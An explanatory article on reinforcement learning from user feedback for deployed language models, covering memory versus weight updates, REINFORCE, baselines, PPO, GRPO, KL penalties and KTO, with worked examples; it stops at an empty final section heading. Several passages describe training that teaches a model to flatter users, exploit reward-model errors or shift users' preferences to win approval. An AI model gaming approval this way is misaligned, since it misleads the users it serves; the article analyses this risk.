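# Reinforcement learning for improving deployed models, and the neural networks used with it

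## Deployed models that keep learning: the basic ideas

Most AI systems stop learning when their developers release them. Some developers continue training a system after release by recording how people react to its answers, turning those reactions into scores, and using the scores to adjust the system. They usually use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries different actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In a game such as Go, the score is reliable because the rules determine who won. People's reactions are much less reliable because users approve of answers that help them, but also of answers that flatter them or merely sound confident. The central question is therefore whether learning from users makes a model more useful to them or only better at winning their approval.

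### Networks, weights and answers

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple connected units called neurons. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one neuron's activity influences another's. The weights start random. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network does something useful. What it has learned is stored in its weights, and a modern language model usually has billions of them.

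A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. The text the network can take into account at one time is its context, and the maximum length of that text is its context window. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the magazine Transformer, several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens.

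A deployed model is one that real users or customers are already using. Its weights change only during training, no matter how many people ask it questions. As Transformer notes, even telling a chatbot mid-conversation that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. To update the weights using that praise, somebody has to collect it and run training again.

Take an assistant with two buttons under each answer, thumbs up and thumbs down. A user pastes in a business plan and asks whether it is any good. The assistant could list the plan's weaknesses, praise it, or ask who the customers are. Each of these is an action. The model, seen as a rule that gives every possible action a probability, is a policy; say that this one lists weaknesses 50% of the time, praises 30% of the time and asks a question the other 20%. (A real model gives probabilities to tokens, and the probability of a whole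 answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each of these percentages lumps together a vast number of wordings.)

The reward is a number that scores the action. The company might count a thumbs-up as +1, a thumbs-down as −1 and silence as 0. If praise then earns 0.6 on average and a list of weaknesses earns 0.2, training for a higher average reward will tend to shift probability from criticism towards praise. It will do so whether or not the plans are sound, because a thumbs-up from a flattered user counts the same as one from a grateful user.

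Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are explicit feedback, because the user presses the button to give an opinion. Developers also use implicit feedback, which they infer from behaviour. A user who copies an answer into a document was probably satisfied, and one who rephrases the question probably was not. Since many answers get no rating, a company may train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the reward an answer would have received.

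After a round of training, the company saves the new weights as a checkpoint, a version of the model that it can test, release or replace with an older one. Before releasing the checkpoint to everyone, the company can run an A/B test, in which software randomly assigns users to the old or new version and the company compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the checkpoint rather than from something like a holiday week. But the test covers only what the company chose to measure. For example, if it measures the share of thumbs-up ratings, the version that praises more business plans may well win.

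### Three things that people call learning

Researchers write a policy as π_θ(y | c), the probability of answer y given the context c and the weights θ. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) points out that, because the policy depends on both, experience can change a model's later behaviour through either the context or the weights. People commonly confuse the two when they say that an AI "learns". Changes made through the context can be short-lived or long-lived.

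The short-lived form happens within the current conversation. If the user with the business plan writes "be harsher", the next answer is harsher because those words are now in the context. A new conversation starts without them. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

A memory makes the effect last. Software saves a note (such as "wants blunt criticism") in a database outside the model and copies it into the context when it looks relevant. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested a fairly elaborate version on simulated customer service for a bank, without changing the model's weights. After each conversation, the model is told whether it succeeded and writes one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". It can search the accumulated rules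 in later conversations.

Changing the weights is different from saving a note. The company gathers ratings and uses them to train the model, which shifts the model's probabilities without taking up room in the context. If the company releases the new weights to everybody, the change also reaches people who never rated anything. Changing the weights is riskier than saving a note, because an update that helps with one task can hurt others. In bad cases the network loses many of its old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common precaution is to leave the main network unchanged and train a small set of added weights called an adapter, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This still counts as changing the weights, and a company can keep separate adapters for separate customers.

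Reinforcement learning on a deployed model means weight change. An assistant that remembers a customer's name has usually done nothing of the sort.

### How often the weights change

In 2026, developers commonly update deployed models through occasional releases. A developer collects feedback for weeks or months, mixes some of it with other training data, then trains, tests and releases a new checkpoint. The weights stay fixed until the next release. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which used thumbs ratings as one of its rewards, followed this pattern. Tablan and colleagues write that developers update the models behind deployed agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) infrequently, if at all. The reasons they give are the training infrastructure required, the risk of forgetting, and the need to repeat evaluation and safety checks for every update. *Memento-Skills*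 (2026) gives much the same explanation. Both works promote memory systems, so they have a reason to emphasize the drawbacks of updating weights. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who would like weights to change far more often, also treats a main model that updates every day as a future development in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026).

A few developers update their deployed models in repeated batches, every few hours or days. *Continuous learning for agents is splitting into two worlds* (2026) reports that the maker of the code editor Cursor needs one and a half to two hours after releasing a version to obtain new training data from it. *Continual Learning in Token Space*, a summary of an article by the agent company Letta, treats Cursor as the notable exception among production language models.

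For language models, updating during use is so far mostly a research topic. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system behind an ordinary chat interface that stores past episodes and repeatedly trains the model on them while it stays in use. There is also commercial interest. The start-up Engram advertises that its "models are always training", a line its founders discuss in *Memory and Continual Learning*, an episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast. The idea is already familiar outside language models. The publication Transformer gives the example of social media feeds, which adapt to users' interests in real time.

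When the gap between updates is short, the feedback is about nearly the same model that is now being trained, but a long gap leaves time to find damage before it reaches users. Transformer warns that if a chatbot updated on every piece of feedback, hostile users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would eventually make it forget its original training.

### Whether the weights need to change at all

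In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel argues that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data. He says that 30% to 50% of a company's computing goes to serving users, and that this work does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet only real use shows what customers want the model for and which mistakes it makes inside their organisations. "Throwing away" is too strong, since developers do train on some user ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but the complaint is fairer about the information that ratings don't capture.

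Waste is only part of Patel's case. Companies now train models by having many copies attempt the same task in a simulator that resets after each try. This works for programming but not for winning a court case or building a business, where each attempt happens once, in the real world, and the result may take months or years. Patel says the information relevant to such work can be found only in practice. He also doubts that a context can hold it all, because a store of text that grows with every user does not scale, whereas learning into the weights compresses experience, which helps a model to generalise. In his August essay, he imagines a queue of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each may read the notes of everyone before them, but none will play well on the first try, however long the queue.

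The main difficulty, which Patel himself raises, is that models need enormous numbers of examples to learn anything through training, and a handful of lawsuits is too few. His argument therefore supports inventing better training methods more than applying today's methods more often.

By contrast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in a February 2026 interview with Patel that he thought most of the benefit of continual learning would arrive without it. Patel had suggested that programming is a special case, because the code is already a written memory of the work, and few other jobs have one. Amodei answered that this showed how much a context can do, since a new programmer may need six months to get to know a company's code, while a model can take the code into its context. He later said that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. Patel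 objected that context windows had barely grown in about two years and that users report worse results when the windows are very full. Amodei called longer context an engineering problem that involves training at greater lengths and finding room in the chips' memory. He said Anthropic was also working on continual learning and that there was a good chance of a solution within a year or two.

The LessWrong post *When Memories Get Good* (2026) describes how that could work. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that stay in its context permanently, and saves longer documentation to disk. The post illustrates the capacity with made-up numbers. If half of a million-token window is reserved for the current task, and the model does ten tasks a day with 1,000 tokens of notes each, it adds 10,000 tokens a day and fills the other half in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, that half would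 last 500 days. Around then, the developer releases a better model, which inherits the notes and condenses them. A customer with privately trained weights might have to repeat the training, and would lose the savings from running many people's requests through one set of weights. Patel concedes the second point and estimates that computing could be a hundred times less efficient for an individual with a personal set of weights.

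Notes also have problems. The LessWrong author admits that current models are not very good at writing or using them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which favours memory over constant retraining, warns that a growing memory store returns irrelevant entries and accumulates bad ones.

Experiments partly support both camps. Mirtaheri and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using a model with about nine billion weights and 109 tasks in four settings, among them repairing one code library and fixing faulty database queries. The tasks in each setting arrived one after another, and the researchers scored the model on each task before letting it learn from that task. With no learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning on an adapter raised this to 37.0%. Keeping past attempts in the context, with the weights fixed, raised it to 49.4%,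 and doing both gave 51.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from context, and the 2.2 points gained by adding reinforcement learning are modest beside standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. A second way of updating the weights, which trained the model to match its own predictions made with hindsight, gave 27.1%, slightly worse than no learning.

Reinforcement learning seems to have added a habit of checking answers. With past attempts in its context, the model took shortcuts, often submitting an answer without checking it, and the weight updates restored some of the checking. The task sequences were also short. On the longest, with 44 tasks, reinforcement learning alone did as well as context alone.

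Tablan and colleagues report larger gains from memory. With their memory system, one model's success rate was 1.6 times its rate without the system when the only feedback was success or failure, and 2.6 times when the model received the correct steps after each failure. However, their company makes the system, and the model attempted the same 97 tasks four times, so some of the improvement came from recalling answers it had already received.

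Fallah and colleagues found the reverse on a task with an adversary, where weight updates carried over better to later cases than context did, with less forgetting. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), models played two small puzzle games and wrote down lessons. Their success rose until the notes crowded the context. Training the lessons into the weights took the models past that level, and the next round started from there. This training taught the model to answer without the notes as it had answered with them. It used no reward, so it was not reinforcement learning.

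These results favour dividing the work between context and weights over relying on either alone. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, a 2026 position paper, proposes using context for quick adaptation and new knowledge, and weights for slower, steadier changes in ability. A bank's refund policy, for example, belongs in a note. A tendency to check work before handing it over seems more a matter for the weights, as does a tendency to flatter. But in the experiments whose figures are given above, programs did the grading, so flattery could not raise a model's score.

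There are several kinds of evidence about learning from real users, and some are stronger than others. Mathematical analysis can show what training on a given reward will do if its assumptions hold. Comparisons of networks show which designs learn reliably, though mostly in simulators. Developers' reports describe systems with real customers, but the developers have a product to sell. Randomised tests can show that an update changed whatever the company measured. Laboratory experiments, often with simulated users, can look for harms that no company would knowingly inflict on its customers. Incident reports prove that a failure happened but don't show how common it is.

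## Theory: how a reward changes a network's weights

A user's thumbs-up shows that one answer pleased one person. It doesn't show what a better answer would have been, or which of the model's billions of weights were responsible for the rated one. Without a correct output for comparison, reinforcement learning uses the rating to change the probability of the answer the model gave. Software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that probability, and the rating determines whether the weights are adjusted to make the answer more or less likely, and by how much.

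### The policy gradient for a single decision

Suppose a user asks something, the model answers once, and the user rates the answer. As before, c is the context, y is an answer, θ stands for all the weights, and π_θ(y | c) is the probability of the answer. R(c, y) is the reward that the answer earns. The model's average reward in this context is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | c) R(c, y)

where Σ_y means "add up over all possible answers". If praise has a probability of 0.3 and earns 0.6, for example, it contributes 0.18 to the total. Training tries to make J larger.

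To do so, it needs the gradient of J, written ∇J. This is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which J would change if that weight alone increased slightly. A small step along the gradient raises J. The weights affect the probabilities of the answers but not the reward for any particular answer, so

∇J(θ) = Σ_y R(c, y) ∇π_θ(y | c)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it requires a rating for every answer the model could have given. But a standard identity from calculus helps. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π equals π × ∇log π. Substituting this gives

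∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | c) R(c, y) ∇log π_θ(y | c) = E[R(c, y) ∇log π_θ(y | c)]

Here E means the average over answers that the model itself produces. The company can estimate an average from samples. It lets the model answer, waits for the rating, and changes the weights by

θ ← θ + α R(c, y) ∇log π_θ(y | c)

where the arrow means "becomes" and α is the step size, a positive number that the developers choose. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, the simplest policy-gradient method. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the name abbreviates a description of the formula: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is α, the eligibility is ∇log π, and the offset is a number subtracted from the reward, which the formula above leaves out for now.

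*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) applies the same result to a model that suggests code edits as programmers type. The context is the state of the user's code, the action is a suggestion, and the reward depends on whether the user accepts it.

The formula is easiest to follow in a model with a single weight. Suppose the model gives either a brief answer or a long one, and its only weight is a score h for the brief answer. The probability of a brief answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), which is 0.5 when the score is 0. The gradient of log p is 1 − p, or 0.5. The model picks the brief answer and receives a thumbs-up worth +1. With a step size of 1, the score rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5, from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of a brief answer rises to about 0.62. A second thumbs-up for a brief answer would add only 0.38 to the score, because 1 − p has shrunk, and would raise the probability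 to about 0.71. If the first answer had instead received a thumbs-down worth −1, the score would have fallen to −0.5 and the probability to about 0.38.

Real networks differ from this one in two ways that matter for live feedback. First, all their answers depend on shared weights, so a thumbs-up for a brief answer about tax may also shorten the model's answers about medicine. Second, each answer consists of many tokens. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the whole response as one decision, as many methods for language models do. The logarithm of the response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so one rating pushes all those probabilities in the same direction. If a user approves of an answer with nine good sentences and one false one, the update makes the false sentence more probable too.

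### Baselines and the advantage

REINFORCE is right on average, but individual updates can be badly wrong. Suppose users like both brief and long answers but prefer brief ones, so a brief answer always earns 0.8 and a long one 0.6. The score for brevity starts at 0 and the step size is 1. If the model picks the brief answer, the score rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If it picks the long answer, that answer becomes more probable because its reward is positive, and the score for brevity falls by 0.3. The average change is a rise of 0.05, which is in the correct direction, but the individual changes are six to eight times as large. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as the central difficulty of policy gradients, which are easy to write down but hard to estimate with low variance (without large random swings).

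The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, b, from the reward. The baseline is roughly the reward expected in that context, here 0.7. A brief answer now counts as +0.1 and raises the score for brevity by 0.05. A long answer counts as −0.1 and becomes less probable, which also raises the score for brevity by 0.05. The average change is the same as before, but it no longer varies from one answer to the next.

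Subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on which answer the model picked. On average, the baseline removes b × Σ_y ∇π_θ(y | c) from the gradient. This sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so any increase in some must equal the decrease in the others.

The difference between the reward and the baseline is the advantage:

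A(c, y) = R(c, y) − b(c)

The advantage, an answer's reward minus a baseline, measures how much better the answer did than expected. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* gives the expected reward for the prompt as the baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate. This is exactly true in the example above, but in general the best baseline gives extra weight to answers with large gradients. Developers don't know the expected reward, so they have to estimate it.

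The advantage is especially useful for lopsided ratings. If 95% of a product's ratings are thumbs-up, worth +1, and the rest are thumbs-down, worth −1, the average rating is 0.9. A thumbs-up has an advantage of 0.1, while a thumbs-down has an advantage of −1.9 and moves the weights 19 times as far, other things being equal.

### Learning what actions are worth

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Another family first learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, then favours the actions with the highest predictions. This prediction is called the action's value, usually written Q. Suppose the estimated value of a brief answer is 0.5, and the next brief answer earns a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 1, to 0.55.

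Matters get harder when the reward comes at the end of a long exchange. Imagine a support assistant helping a customer with a broken printer. It earns 1 if the printer works at the end and 0 otherwise. Temporal-difference learning updates a prediction without waiting for the end, using the next prediction in place of the final result. Let V(s) be the predicted reward from situation s onwards. After one step, which brings an immediate reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the method computes

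δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and adds αδ to V(s). The number γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Say the prediction is 0.4 when the customer has described the fault. The assistant asks for the printer's model number, and the prediction rises to 0.7. There is no reward yet, so with γ = 1 the difference δ is 0.3. A step size of 0.1 raises the earlier prediction to 0.43. Over many conversations, information about the outcome spreads backwards from the last step to the first.

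Q-learning applies the same idea to actions:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term "max" refers to the highest-valued action available in the next situation, whether or not the system took it. Q-learning can therefore learn from logs in which another version of the system chose the actions. If the estimates are stored in a table with one entry for every combination of situation and action, they are guaranteed to converge to the correct values as long as the system keeps trying every combination and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

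The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks in general, since changing the estimate for one situation also changes it for others. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reported that Q-learning with such approximations failed on many simple problems and was poorly understood. The "max" can also cause overestimates. If ten actions are all worth exactly 0 but the estimates contain random errors, the highest estimate will probably be above 0, and the method will favor an action that is no better than the others. To find the maximum, a program can easily compare the values of twenty news articles, but it can't compare those of every paragraph that a language model might write.

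Actor-critic methods combine the two families. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions, and the critic is a network that learns to predict values by temporal differences. The actor's policy-gradient update uses advantages computed from the critic's predictions. In the printer example, the critic's prediction rose by 0.3 when the assistant asked for the model number. The update can therefore make that question more probable before anybody knows whether the printer will work.

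This is faster than waiting for the outcome and involves less random variation, but if the critic is wrong, the actor learns the wrong lesson. A common compromise, generalized advantage estimation, adds up the critic's successive differences:

A = δ₁ + (γλ)δ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

With λ = 0, the sum contains only the first difference and depends heavily on the critic. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions largely cancel out, leaving the rewards that followed minus the critic's initial prediction. Developers usually choose a λ between the two.

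### One decision or many

This machinery is often unnecessary. If the system makes one decision, the reward arrives soon afterwards, and the decision doesn't affect the situations that follow, the problem is a contextual bandit. (The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The player chooses among several levers, with some information about which one might pay out.) Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, used this approach at Yahoo. Their algorithm chose an article using information about the reader and the articles, observed whether the reader clicked, and adjusted its later choices. It obtained 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the context, and its advantage was larger when data were scarce. The reward was a click, so the result doesn't show whether readers were glad to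 have read the articles.

Thumbs ratings on single answers fit the bandit model reasonably well. Jain's formula for code suggestions also has the bandit form, since it draws the states of users' code from a distribution that doesn't depend on the model that makes the suggestions. This is a simplification, because when a programmer accepts a suggestion, it becomes part of the code from which the model makes its next one.

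The bandit model fails when the benefit of an action comes later. An assistant that asks a clarifying question may get no immediate reward, and may even annoy the user, yet solve the problem three turns later. Bandit training on immediate ratings would teach it to guess instead. The full theory replaces the immediate reward with the return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow an action. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, a reward of 1 that arrives ten turns later adds about 0.35 to the return.

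In the full problem, changing the policy also changes which situations arise, in ways that depend on users and that nobody can write down. The policy gradient theorem shows that developers don't need to work out this effect. If they collect conversations with the current policy and multiply each ∇log π by the return that followed, the average still points in the direction that increases expected return. They can leave out rewards that came before an action, because the action can't have caused them.

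The drawback of a longer horizon is a noisier signal. Suppose a company rewards its model when a customer renews a subscription after 200 conversations in a month. All 200 conversations get credit for the renewal, which may have had more to do with the price. A return also includes rewards that the model gains by changing what users want or expect, and a longer horizon gives it more opportunity to do this.

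### The cost of exploring on live users

A model can learn how users rate an answer only if it sometimes gives that answer. If it stops writing long answers, the company will never notice that users have begun to prefer them. Reinforcement learning therefore needs exploration, which means trying actions that don't currently look best. Policy-gradient methods explore automatically because software picks answers at random according to their probabilities. Schulman and colleagues suggest adding an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping those probabilities spread out. Many bandit systems simply take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one in, say, 5% of cases.

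A bad choice in a simulator uses some computing time, but on a live service it gives someone a worse answer. In the example where brief answers earn 0.8 and long ones 0.6, a model that picks each half the time earns an average of 0.1 less per answer than one that is always brief. Over a million answers, that loss is equivalent to 100,000 thumbs-up. Researchers call the total loss regret, and bandit algorithms are designed to keep it small.

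Small improvements take the most ratings to detect. By a common statistical rule of thumb, it takes about 80 ratings of each answer to tell one that pleases 80% of users from one that pleases 60%. Telling 71% from 70% takes more than 30,000 ratings of each. Average reward is also a poor measure of harm when a single mistake can be serious. An assistant that answers medical questions shouldn't recommend different doses to see which gets the best ratings. A developer can reduce the danger by letting the model vary the tone or length of its answers but not its safety advice, although the model then learns only about tone and length.

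Li and colleagues offer a way to reuse data from exploration. They argue that once a system has shown randomly chosen articles to some readers and logged their clicks, the log is enough to evaluate any bandit algorithm reliably, without showing the algorithm's choices to new readers.

### Old data and importance weights

The policy gradient averages over answers from the model being trained, so once the weights change, the formula no longer fits the data already collected. Data are called on-policy if they come from the current version of the model and off-policy otherwise. Jain says this is why the company sends new checkpoints to users quickly, since after each update it has samples only from the previous policy.

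Using old data as if they were new can push a model in the wrong direction. Take the model whose probability of a brief answer has just risen from 0.5 to 0.62. Brief answers still earn 0.8 and long ones 0.6, so the probability should continue to rise. But the old log is half brief answers and half long ones. Each brief answer in the log pushes the score up by 0.8 × 0.38, or about 0.30, and each long one pushes it down by 0.6 × 0.62, or about 0.37. The average push is −0.03, which makes the better answer less probable. The old log contains too many long answers for the new policy. (Subtracting a baseline of 0.7 would restore the right direction in this simple case, though not the right size.)

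Importance weights correct the mismatch. Each old example counts in proportion to the probability of its answer under the new policy, divided by the probability under the old one:

ρ = π_new(y | c) / π_old(y | c)

The weight is 0.62/0.5, or about 1.24, for a brief answer and 0.38/0.5, or 0.76, for a long one. With these weights, the average push becomes +0.05, the same as fresh data would have given.

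To use the method, the company must have recorded the old probabilities or kept the old checkpoint to recompute them. The old version must also have had some chance of producing every answer the new one might give, because no weight can make up for an answer missing from the log. Long answers can get extreme weights, because the weight for a whole answer is the product of the weights for its tokens. If each of 100 tokens has a weight of 1.05, the product is about 130. A few examples can then outweigh all the rest. Developers can limit the weights or rescale them to average 1, which reduces the random variation but introduces some bias.

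Importance weights correct only for changes in the model. If users ask about holiday travel in August and exam revision in December, the answer probabilities don't reflect that shift, so the August ratings may still be misleading after the correction.

### PPO: stopping an update before it goes too far

Fresh data from users are slow to arrive, so developers would like to use each batch for several updates. Schulman and colleagues report that doing this with the plain policy gradient often changes the policy so much that it ruins it. Their method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), reuses the data but removes the incentive to move far from the version that produced them. For each action, training tries to increase

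min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is the importance weight, A is the advantage, and "clip" replaces any number outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

In the earlier example of a single thumbs-up, the advantage is +1. At the start, ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect, so the first step is the same as in REINFORCE. It raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.62 and ρ to 1.24. The expression is now the smaller of 1.24 and 1.2. It would stay at 1.2 if the probability rose further, so its gradient is zero and the same thumbs-up can't push the probability any higher. The probability ends slightly above the limit of 0.6 because the first step was large enough to pass it. With a step size of 0.1, training would take nine steps and stop at a probability of about 0.61.

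After a thumbs-down, training on that answer stops lowering its probability once it has fallen by a fifth. The "min" makes the rule one-sided. If updates from other examples have made a well-rated answer much less probable, clipping doesn't apply, and training can raise its probability again. Those other updates can also move a probability outside the clipping range, since all the answers share weights. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that clipping only approximates a trust region, a strict limit on how far the policy may move in one update.

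Schulman and colleagues compared the alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. They scaled the scores so that a policy acting at random got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. Without any limit on the updates, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, mainly because of a very low score on one task. Replacing clipping with a penalty for change gave an average of 0.74 at best. The experiment shows that limiting the updates matters, but its networks were tiny, with two layers of 64 neurons, and its rewards came from a simulator, so it can't establish the best limit for a language model.

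Clipping also restricts changes only within each round. When the company collects a new batch, the current policy becomes the old policy and the weight returns to 1. A probability of 0.5 can therefore rise to 0.6 in the first round, 0.72 in the second and 0.86 in the third without exceeding the limit in any round.

### GRPO: comparing answers to the same question

PPO normally needs a critic, which for a language model is often a second network about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced a way to do without it called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model gives several answers to the same question, and the average reward of the group acts as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

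A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in the first and last answers becomes more probable, and every token in the other two becomes less probable. PPO's clipping applies as before. If only one answer had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.7 and each failure's about −0.6, so a success is reinforced more strongly when it is rare. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group.

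DeepSeek trained a model with seven billion weights on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 answers to each. Its score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on a test of competition problems and from 82.9% to 88.2% on school-level word problems.

GRPO is awkward to use with live feedback because it needs several answers to the same question, and a user normally sees only one. A company could show the same person several answers, or use a reward model to score the answers that nobody saw, but then the model being trained learns partly from a prediction of what users would say. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how much the scores differ. If a reward model gives scores of 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.51, the advantages are again +1, −1, −1 and +1, even though the differences may be only noise.

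### The KL penalty

Since many small updates can add up to a large one, developers often add a cost for moving away from a fixed reference version, such as the model before reinforcement learning began. The cost uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL = Σ_y π(y | c) log[π(y | c) / π_ref(y | c)]

The KL divergence is zero when the trained and reference versions give the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. If the reference version gives brief and long answers equal probabilities, moving to 0.62 and 0.38 produces a divergence of about 0.03, while moving to 0.9 and 0.1 produces 0.37. Training maximises the average reward minus β × KL, so a larger β penalises divergence more strongly.

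The best policy under this rule has an exact formula, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, reproduce. Each answer's probability is proportional to

π_ref(y | c) × e^(R(c, y)/β)

In the running example, where the rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, the best probability for a brief answer is 0.55 if β is 1, 0.88 if β is 0.1, and above 0.99 if β is 0.04, the value that DeepSeek used. The same difference in rewards can therefore produce a slight preference or a near-certainty, depending on the β that the developer chooses.

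The penalty helps preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure, such as writing grammatical sentences, and it limits over-optimisation, in which a model exploits the errors of a reward model. But it measures only how much the model has changed from the reference version, so it discourages improvements as well as damage. If the reference version already flatters users, the penalty makes the flattery harder to remove.

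The choice of reference matters a great deal for a model updated over many rounds. In one variant of DeepSeek's procedure, the current model becomes the new reference at the start of each round, so the penalty limits the change within a round but not the total over many rounds. Some developers omit the penalty, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model on mathematics and has a program check the answers. Omitting it is riskier when the reward is human approval, because a model can more easily win approval without doing the task well.

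### KTO: learning from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

Many methods for training on human preferences need pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled with which one the person preferred. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on stored pairs without a separate reward model. Thumbs ratings rarely come in such pairs. For example, one user may like an answer about taxes while another dislikes an answer about gardening.

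Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimization, for such data. It takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose research showed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. For each rated answer, KTO computes d = log[π(y | c)/π_ref(y | c)], which measures how much more probable the answer has become since the reference version. It then compares d with z, an estimate of the KL divergence between the two versions. Training tries to increase

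λ_D σ(β(d − z)) for an answer with a thumbs-up, and

λ_U σ(β(z − d)) for an answer with a thumbs-down

The function σ is the S-shaped curve that turned a score into a probability in the first example. β controls how quickly the curve flattens, and the two λ numbers set how much each kind of rating counts. A thumbs-up makes an answer more probable relative to the reference version, and a thumbs-down makes it less probable.

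Because the curve is flat at both ends, answers with extreme values of d have little effect on the weights. This protects the model from some mistaken ratings, such as a thumbs-up on an answer it has learned to avoid, but it also means KTO may ignore a correct rating that contradicts what the model has learned.

The λ numbers also compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the total weight of the good examples is between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. For a product with 9,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, each thumbs-down would count six to nine times as much as a thumbs-up.

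In experiments, KTO did as well as DPO or better on models with one to 30 billion weights. It still beat DPO on one seven-billion-weight model after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. To imitate unpaired ratings, they also used KTO to train a model on only one answer per prompt, which left 72% less data. Another language model judged its answers better than reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. The margins of error were nearly four points, so the result is stronger evidence that KTO can work without pairs than that it is better than DPO.

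Ethayarajh and colleagues used no training data from a live product. They mostly split existing preference pairs into "good" and "bad" answers, and they left repeated training on fresh feedback to future work. They note that standard KTO favours the majority when users disagree. Like the other methods here, KTO reduces each reaction to a single number, whereas self-distillation from replies also uses what the user wrote.

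### What the theory guarantees

A sufficiently small REINFORCE step is guaranteed to raise the average measured reward in expectation, but an unlucky batch can still lower it. If the steps shrink on a suitable schedule, the weights should settle where no small change would raise the reward further, although a very different set of weights might do much better.

These results assume that the data come from the current policy or have correct importance weights, and that users keep asking similar questions and rating answers the same way. PPO and GRPO depart from the exact formula by clipping updates, reusing data and rescaling rewards, so the support for them comes more from experiments than from proofs.

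Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the reward that the company measures. In the business plan example, the average rating is 0.6 for praise and 0.2 for criticism. Suppose that the model now gives each with probability 0.5, and that an expert scoring how much each answer really helps would give 0.1 to praise and 0.5 to criticism. If training raises the probability of praise to 0.62, the average rating rises from 0.40 to about 0.45, but the average benefit falls from 0.30 to about 0.25. The algorithm has worked as the theorem says, and more data would only make it move more reliably in the same direction.

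With two possible answers, training on approval helps users when the better-rated answer is also the more useful one. With many answers and shared weights, it helps when the angle between the gradient of approval and the gradient of usefulness is less than 90 degrees. This may well be true for code that either runs or crashes in front of the user, but it is more doubtful for advice whose results appear months later. A developer can't check this from ratings alone, because doing so requires a separate measure of usefulness.

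The guarantee also covers only the average reward across people whose reactions the company records. If an update raises the reward by 0.1 for 90% of them and lowers it by 0.5 for the other 10%, the average still rises by 0.04. Users who never press either button affect the result only if the company can infer their opinions some other way.

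## The neural networks used, and experiments that compare them

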